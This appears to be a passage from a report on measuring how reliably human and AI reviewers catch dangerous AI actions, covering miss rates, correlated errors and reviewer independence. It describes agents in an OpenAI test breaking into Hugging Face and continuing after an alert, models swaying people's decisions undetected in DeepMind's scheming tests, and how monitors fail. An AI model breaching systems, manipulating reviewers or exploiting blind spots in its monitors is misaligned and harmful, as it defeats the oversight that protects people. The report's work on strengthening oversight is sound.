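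From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The simulation covers 27 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, that start at or above that rate. The table shows how many of them could get below it if reviewers checked only the flags, or if they also searched the cases without flags:

| Assumption | Flags only | Flags, then unflagged cases |
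|---|---|---|
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| AI system flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| Both rates are 80% | 19 | 26 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI system flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 |

When reviewers check only what the AI system flags, their failures matter as much as the system's. If either's success rate falls to 60%, reviewers correct 48% of the detectable errors and 17 jurisdictions reach the target. This matches the basic risk formula, which multiplies the two rates.

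When reviewers also search unflagged cases, their own failures do slightly more harm. They may find an error that the AI system missed in an unflagged case, but they do not return to a case after checking its flags. A flag can therefore reduce safety if reviewers treat a case as finished once they have dealt with the flag. The difference here is only one jurisdiction, so the effect may be small.

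Chohlas-Wood assumed catch rates of 60%, 80% and 100%, and that reviewers never tire. At five minutes a flag, a reviewer could check 96 flags in eight hours. If Turan's curve with a capacity of 25 applied, that reviewer would catch about 57% of the real errors over the day, slightly below the simulation's most pessimistic rate. There is no evidence that the curve fits benefit reviewers, but the calculation shows 60% is not an extreme assumption.

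### How to measure what reviewers miss

Neither the two simulations nor Passi and Singh's fieldwork provides a measured miss rate that an assessor could put into the risk formula.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted warnings neglected by software agents, not by human operators. They used a language model to label what went wrong in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault.

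These figures can't be used to estimate how often people miss warnings, and they probably overstate how often agents ignore them. The study included only failed runs, so it left out any that succeeded because the agent noticed a warning and corrected the error.

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss dangerous actions by sending them test alerts about fictional ones. Refusing a fictional action does little harm, and approving it does none if the system is set up not to carry it out. If reviewers approve none of 100 such actions, then by the rule of three their true miss rate on similar tests could still be about 3%.

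The same method could replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve with a measured one. The organisation would place some tests early in a shift and others late, and compare the miss rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, it would need about 140 tests in each period.

State auditors for SNAP take a random sample of cases and investigate them thoroughly, re-examining files and interviewing recipients again. Unlike tests of the reviewers, a similar audit of an AI agent's work could find dangerous actions that the software never flagged.

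### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its account in August as the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* adds that OpenAI's teams did not raise the alarm then.

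A monitoring tool then alerted OpenAI on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the evaluation continued. OpenAI concluded in hindsight that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026).

In May, people saw a problem but did not pass it on, so there was no alert for anyone to answer. The June alert is closer to a missed flag, because it concerned real misbehaviour and did not lead OpenAI to stop the test. Staff could still have investigated it and misjudged the danger.

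Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to understand how the agents had behaved, which is a separate question from how staff handled the alerts.

OpenAI found that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour, but it had not applied them to these tests. Better detection would help, but the June alert shows that detection alone may not be enough. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem is not resolved. The pause is probably the more important change, because it works even if staff do not respond to the alert.

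The default matters because the attack was fast. A member of IANS's faculty points out that the agents went from compromising one Hugging Face worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An alert after 30 minutes could have left most of that time for a response, but if it reached nobody, the attack could have finished overnight.

CyberScoop also reports that OpenAI found the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This reduces *h*, the number of hazards in the risk formula, and so lowers the risk even if people miss the same share of flags.

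### The objection to DeepMind's safety case

Some AI developers rely on human oversight when they argue that a system is safe. Google DeepMind did so in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their employer. An AI system under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as a top human to cause such harm, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini was not.

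*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that DeepMind had not justified its reliance on oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they could shut the system down. Without those details, nobody can estimate how often reviewers would miss a dangerous action or whether they would respond in time.

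They also doubt that overseeing an AI system is much like overseeing an employee. An AI system can work too fast and produce too much for people to realistically review, and many copies of one model may share the same faults. The system may also help write the software that later monitors it. Barrett and colleagues add that reviewers are prone to alert fatigue and automation bias. They also report that in DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time. Those tests support the concern about misleading explanations, but they mainly measured persuasion, so the figures are not general miss rates for flagged actions.

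Two accidents are counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Neither involved stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues use to define severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage meets their definition. One such case refutes an absolute claim, although it does not show how often oversight fails.

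DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft of the review. In its own paper, it had acknowledged that oversight of AI systems might be weaker than oversight of employees, especially if people had to review large amounts of AI-written code. It had also acknowledged that economic pressure could weaken oversight, but it expected its argument to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had intended it as exploratory research. If it was research, the missing details are less serious. They object that the argument is incomplete, but do not claim to have shown that oversight would fail.

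### The duty of human oversight in EU law

Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate.

This duty does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

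Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm they have no means to prevent. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A named overseer and a log of approvals do not establish that it does. Before the duty takes effect, organisations could test how many dangerous actions their reviewers approve when facing the usual number of flags.

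## Deciding whether a second reviewer is independent

If a test shows that one reviewer approves too many dangerous actions, an organisation may add a second. The benefit depends on how often both reviewers miss the same hazard (a joint miss). Two reviewers who each miss one hazard in ten might both miss only one in a hundred, or the second might miss every hazard the first does and add no protection.

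### How often both reviewers miss

Suppose each reviewer misses a share *p* of hazards. If one reviewer's misses do not predict the other's, a share *p*² of hazards is missed by both. Usually the misses are related to some degree. The correlation *ρ* measures this, and is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same hazards.

To find the joint miss rate, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the scores is that average minus *p*². It also equals *ρ* times the variance of one score, which is *p*(1 − *p*). Therefore

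joint miss rate = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each reviewer misses 10% of hazards, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If two reviewers each have a 10% miss rate, a correlation of *ρ* = 0.3 between their misses makes joint misses almost four times as common as they would be if the reviewers were independent. The second reviewer is still useful, because the joint miss rate remains well below 10%. If the reviewers have different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint miss rate is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

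These figures apply only if either reviewer can stop an action. If both have to object before it stops, two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous actions will let through 19%, which is worse than having one reviewer. However, letting either reviewer stop an action also blocks more safe actions. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them, together they refuse almost 10%.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

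Reviewers who have never met can still miss the same hazards. Suppose that 90% of hazards are easy to recognise and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each reviewer misses 55% of those. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are unrelated within each type, the share that both miss is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%.

The two reviewers both miss the same case more than three times as often as the 1% expected from independent reviewers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25 between their misses. Hard cases account for 93% of the joint misses.

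Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a general form of this calculation, which Eckhardt and Lee developed in 1985 for software failures. If *a* and *b* are the two reviewers' chances of missing a particular case, then

joint miss rate = average *a* × average *b* + cov(*a*, *b*).

The covariance is positive when both reviewers tend to struggle with the same cases. Knight and Leveson found this pattern in a 1986 experiment with 27 programs that different people wrote independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

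The covariance can also be negative, in which case two reviewers together miss fewer hazards than independent reviewers would. Suppose half of the hazards are in computer code and half in misleading text. One reviewer misses 2% of the code hazards and 18% of the text hazards, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%. An organisation should therefore choose a second reviewer who tends to find what the first misses, even if that person's overall miss rate is a little higher.

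### Shared causes and the beta factor

Two reviewers also miss the same hazards when a common cause makes both fail. Air traffic control and TCAS are partly separate safeguards, with different sensors and people, but both get an aircraft's altitude from its transponder, a radio device that replies to their signals. If the transponder reports the wrong altitude, the controller's software and another aircraft's TCAS will both use the wrong figure.

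Even a rare common cause can account for most joint failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers fail to resolve 1% of conflicts and TCAS fails to resolve 5% of those, which leaves 0.05% of all conflicts unresolved. If a transponder fault defeats both safeguards in another 0.1% of conflicts, the total rises to about 0.15%. The earlier calculation that multiplied the failure rates of controllers and pilots would not include these shared failures.

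Checks by two people can also fail for the same reason. In the Washington collision, the controller's plan relied on the instructor pilot's lookout, so a mistake by the instructor pilot about which aircraft he was watching could make both fail.

Reliability engineers describe such dependence with the beta factor, the share of one component's failures that have a common cause. If two reviewers each miss 10% of hazards and the beta factor is 0.3, common causes make both miss the same 3% of hazards. Each reviewer independently misses about 7.2% of the rest, for a total of 10%. The joint miss rate is 3% + 97% × (7.2%)², or about 3.5%.

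Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this model to AI systems that audit AI agents. They assume that the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, and choose a beta factor according to how much technology the two share:

| What the agent and its auditor share | Assumed beta factor | Joint miss rate | Agent's misses that the auditor catches |
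|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.0% | 10% |
| Different version of the model, some shared tools or hosting | 0.70 | 7.1% | 29% |
| Different model family, vendor and tools | 0.46 | 4.9% | 51% |
| No AI component in common, with some checks by fixed rules | 0.05 | 1.4% | 86% |

In this model, adding auditors of the same kind soon stops helping. With a beta factor of 0.90, the joint miss rate never falls below 9%, because the auditors all miss the faults that have a common cause. One auditor from a different model family would reduce the rate to 4.9%.

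Most of these beta factors are assumptions. The 0.46 comes indirectly from a 2026 study by Kohli, which found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent ones. For *n* judges with correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

so nine judges worth two implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, and the same figure may not apply to audits. The 0.05 is the top of the range that an engineering standard, IEC 61508, gives for diverse electronic systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that nobody has measured the beta factor for AI auditors.

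The claim that extra reviewers stop helping is also uncertain, because data on pairs of reviewers cannot show whether they miss the same cases because of a common cause or because those cases are hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare their common-cause model with one in which cases vary in difficulty. When both models are set to the same average miss rate and correlation, each gives a joint miss rate of 4.9% for two reviewers. For nine reviewers, the common-cause model gives 4.6% and the difficulty model gives 0.9%. An organisation considering a large panel should therefore test at least three reviewers together.

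### When each reviewer relies on the other

A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. Suppose each would miss 10% of hazards alone, but relaxes because the other is there and misses 25%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 6.25% of the time, which is better than one careful reviewer but far worse than the 1% the organisation might have expected. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 11.9%, and the organisation would have been safer with one reviewer working alone.

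Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested for it with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. While doing two other tasks, the participants monitored an automated process and could check each of its 144 decisions by looking at two measurements. Some worked alone. Others believed they shared the monitoring with the person next to them, but could not see what that person checked. The researchers told this second group that only the team's performance would count.

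People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, while those with a partner each checked about 85. Together, the two partners covered an average of 125 different decisions, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. If they had each checked as many as people working alone did, and chosen which ones independently, they would have covered about 137. The small benefit was due to lower effort, since partners who each checked 85 decisions at random would have covered only about 119. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured effort and not missed hazards.

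*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Each pair's combined results were no better than one person's. But when people expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as those who were alone, and the pairs found more failures than one person did. This suggests that an organisation can prevent much of the loss by telling reviewers that it will measure their performance individually.

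Later experiments found that reviewers do not always put in less effort when paired. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 60 people searched 320 images resembling breast X-rays for a rare letter E among visual noise and the letter F. Some searched alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Partners could not see each other's marks. Inspectors in pairs searched as hard as those working alone, and pairs found 71% of the targets, while a single person found 40%.

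First inspectors missed about 50% of the targets and second inspectors about 54%, so both would have missed about 27% if their misses were independent. Both actually missed 29%, which gives a rough estimate of only 0.07 for the correlation between their misses. Misses probably overlap more when reviewers judge whether an AI agent's action is dangerous than when they look for a letter in random noise, because some dangerous actions look harmless to almost everyone.

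In a second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that seemed to come from a reliable first inspector. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors spent 8.9, and people working alone spent 7.6. The difference between 7.0 and 7.6 seconds was not statistically significant. In the last quarter of the images, the marks stopped appearing, as if the first inspector had become tired or distracted. Second inspectors found 34% of those unmarked targets and people working alone found 36%, so seeing the earlier marks had done little harm.

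Cymek found a much larger loss of effort in earlier experiments where second inspectors saw the first inspector's verdicts and had other tasks at the same time. Reviewers of AI systems often have other work too, so they may be more like those inspectors.

People may also relax when the first reviewer is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to look for defects on circuit boards that a robot had already inspected. Gizmodo reports that participants found fewer defects if they knew a competent robot had checked the boards first.

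An AI reviewer can reduce its checking in a similar way. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct. The experiment used one model with explicit instructions about costs, but the result is a good reason not to tell a second AI reviewer that the first is reliable.

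### How much errors overlap in practice

Using AI models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. For another 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

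Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Even after allowing for company and architecture, they found that more accurate models shared more errors. An organisation that picks the two most accurate models as reviewers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

The 60% describes only questions that both models got wrong. It does not measure how often one model is wrong when the other is, so it is not the correlation *ρ* in the joint miss formula. The measure is useless for reviewers who can only approve or stop an action. They can miss a hazard only by approving the action, so two reviewers who both miss it always agree.

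A small experiment by Zietsman (2026) is closer to actual review. Four AI code reviewers each checked five short programs five times, and each program had one deliberate error. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed the same two errors every time and caught the other three every time, so using both would have caught no more errors than using either alone. Google's Gemini always caught one of the two errors they missed, a mix-up of the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. No reviewer caught the other, which broke a rule about the order of diagnosis codes in medical records.

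Five errors are too few to estimate a correlation, and Zietsman chose them to test the idea that AI reviewers miss the same errors. But the result illustrates why a different model may not help with a rule that all the models lack. An automated test based on the written rule caught the error, though the test's author already knew where the error was.

People and AI models seem to share fewer errors than AI models share with each other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison of doctors and models on 2,133 written medical cases that found this pattern. This supports pairing a person with an AI reviewer before adding a second AI. Some cases are still hard for both. Another study the paper cites found that breast lesions that radiologists have difficulty diagnosing are also difficult for AI.

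That difference can disappear when one reviewer sees the other's answer. In 58 cases from a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, an AI model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first. Doctors can copy the AI's errors too. In another trial, doctors who received incorrect AI recommendations became 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training about AI. Each reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the other's.

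### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

Organisational independence means that reviewers do not answer to the people whose work they review. It depends on who appoints them, who pays them and who can overrule them. Suppose a reviewer recognises and tries to stop 90% of dangerous actions, but a manager who wants the work finished overrules 30% of those decisions. Then 37% of dangerous actions go ahead, 10% because the reviewer missed them and 27% because the manager overruled the reviewer.

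Ghanem and Al-Bander rank this kind of independence in four grades:

- people or systems that review their own work
- a second team that reports to the same managers
- an outside organisation that the reviewed organisation hires and pays
- an outside party that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access

Laws that require audits mostly address this kind of independence. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Under the European Union's AI Act, some high-risk systems go through an internal assessment and others need assessment by an outside body. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, neither law addresses whether the auditor relies on the same AI technology as the system under audit. Under UK government guidance from September 2026, people "independent from the AI project team" should do the testing,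 but the guidance does not specify how independent they must be.

The NTSB does not answer to the FAA, which makes it easier for the NTSB to blame the FAA's decisions for an accident, as it did after the Washington collision. But the NTSB can only recommend changes, so it cannot overrule the FAA.

An outside reviewer can miss the same hazards as an internal one. Ghanem points out that IEEE 1012, a long-standing standard for checking software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Two organisations could meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model, with the same blind spots. Conversely, two colleagues who use different methods may make unrelated errors, even though the same manager can ignore both colleagues.

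Ghanem and Al-Bander's model illustrates this difference. They assume that an outside firm paid by the audited organisation reports 90% of the faults it finds, and an internal team only 60%. In the model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of the faults the agent missed, at least for faults that need an AI auditor's judgement. An internal team with unrelated technology and tamper-proof records catches and reports 51.6%. The sixfold gap depends on invented values and should not guide spending, but it shows how an outside auditor could be the weaker choice.

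Both kinds of independence can fail if the reviewers depend on records that the reviewed party controls. An operator who rewrites an agent's log can hide a dangerous action from every reviewer who reads only that log, whoever employs them. An assessor should check where the reviewers' information comes from and who pays them.

### Testing two reviewers on the same cases

The only reliable way to find out how much two reviewers' errors overlap is to test them on the same cases:

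1. Collect dangerous actions with known answers and mix them with safe ones, in roughly the variety and difficulty that reviewers meet at work.
2. Give both reviewers the same cases in different orders, so that they are not both tired when they reach the same ones.
3. Record each reviewer's judgement before either sees the other's.
4. Count the dangerous actions that both caught, that only the first missed, that only the second missed, and that both missed.
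5. Compare the joint misses with the number that independence would predict, and do this separately for the most serious hazards.

Amoei and colleagues propose a similar audit for doctors and AI models. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, the doctor alone is wrong in 80, the AI alone in 60, and both in 15. The doctor's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases. The example has 15, about twice as many, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.10 between their errors.

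They suggest that a hospital might reject an AI tool if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. That seems too strict as a general rule. In the example, the AI is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the doctor gets wrong, so it could be very useful even though it fails the test. It would be better to set a limit on the joint miss rate, because that rate determines how many hazards get through.

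The strict rule also needs a very large sample. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with truly independent errors would pass in only 3% of 1,000-case audits, and in 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. Smaller samples can answer simpler questions. The table gives approximate numbers for an 80% chance of a clear answer at the usual 5% significance level, if each reviewer misses 10% of hazards:

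| What the organisation wants to establish | Dangerous test cases needed |
|---|---|
| Misses are correlated, if the true correlation is 0.3 | 200 |
| Misses are correlated, if the true correlation is 0.1 | 900 |
| Joint misses are below 2%, if the true rate is 1% | 1,000 |

Safe cases do not count towards these totals, because a reviewer can't miss a hazard in them. They are still needed to keep the test realistic and to measure how many safe actions each reviewer refuses.

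An organisation should not require that two reviewers never miss the same dangerous case in a test. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous cases have a 95% chance of both missing at least one of the same cases in a test of 300, so the organisation would reject almost every such pair.

It takes fewer cases to find out whether the second reviewer helps at all. If the first reviewer misses 30 of 300 dangerous actions and the second catches 20 of those 30, the second probably catches between 47% and 83% of the first's misses in the long run. That range is wide, but all of it is well above zero, so the second reviewer is adding something.

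If an AI reviewer is checking an AI agent, the test should include dangerous actions that the agent produced. Ghanem suggests comparing how often the reviewer misses these with how often it misses errors from other sources. If it misses 30% of the agent's errors and 10% of the others, the reviewer and the agent probably share a blind spot. A test that used only errors planted by people would not reveal it.

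Reviewers who know they are taking a test may work harder than usual, so a good result does not rule out social loafing. The organisation can check for it by inserting test alerts into ordinary work and comparing each reviewer's miss rate with and without a partner. If reviewers miss more alerts with a partner, they need individual feedback or should no longer see each other's decisions. If their individual miss rates stay low but the two reviewers mostly miss the same alerts, the organisation needs a second reviewer with different information or methods. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the AI model, since a new version may make fewer errors but share more of them with the other reviewer.
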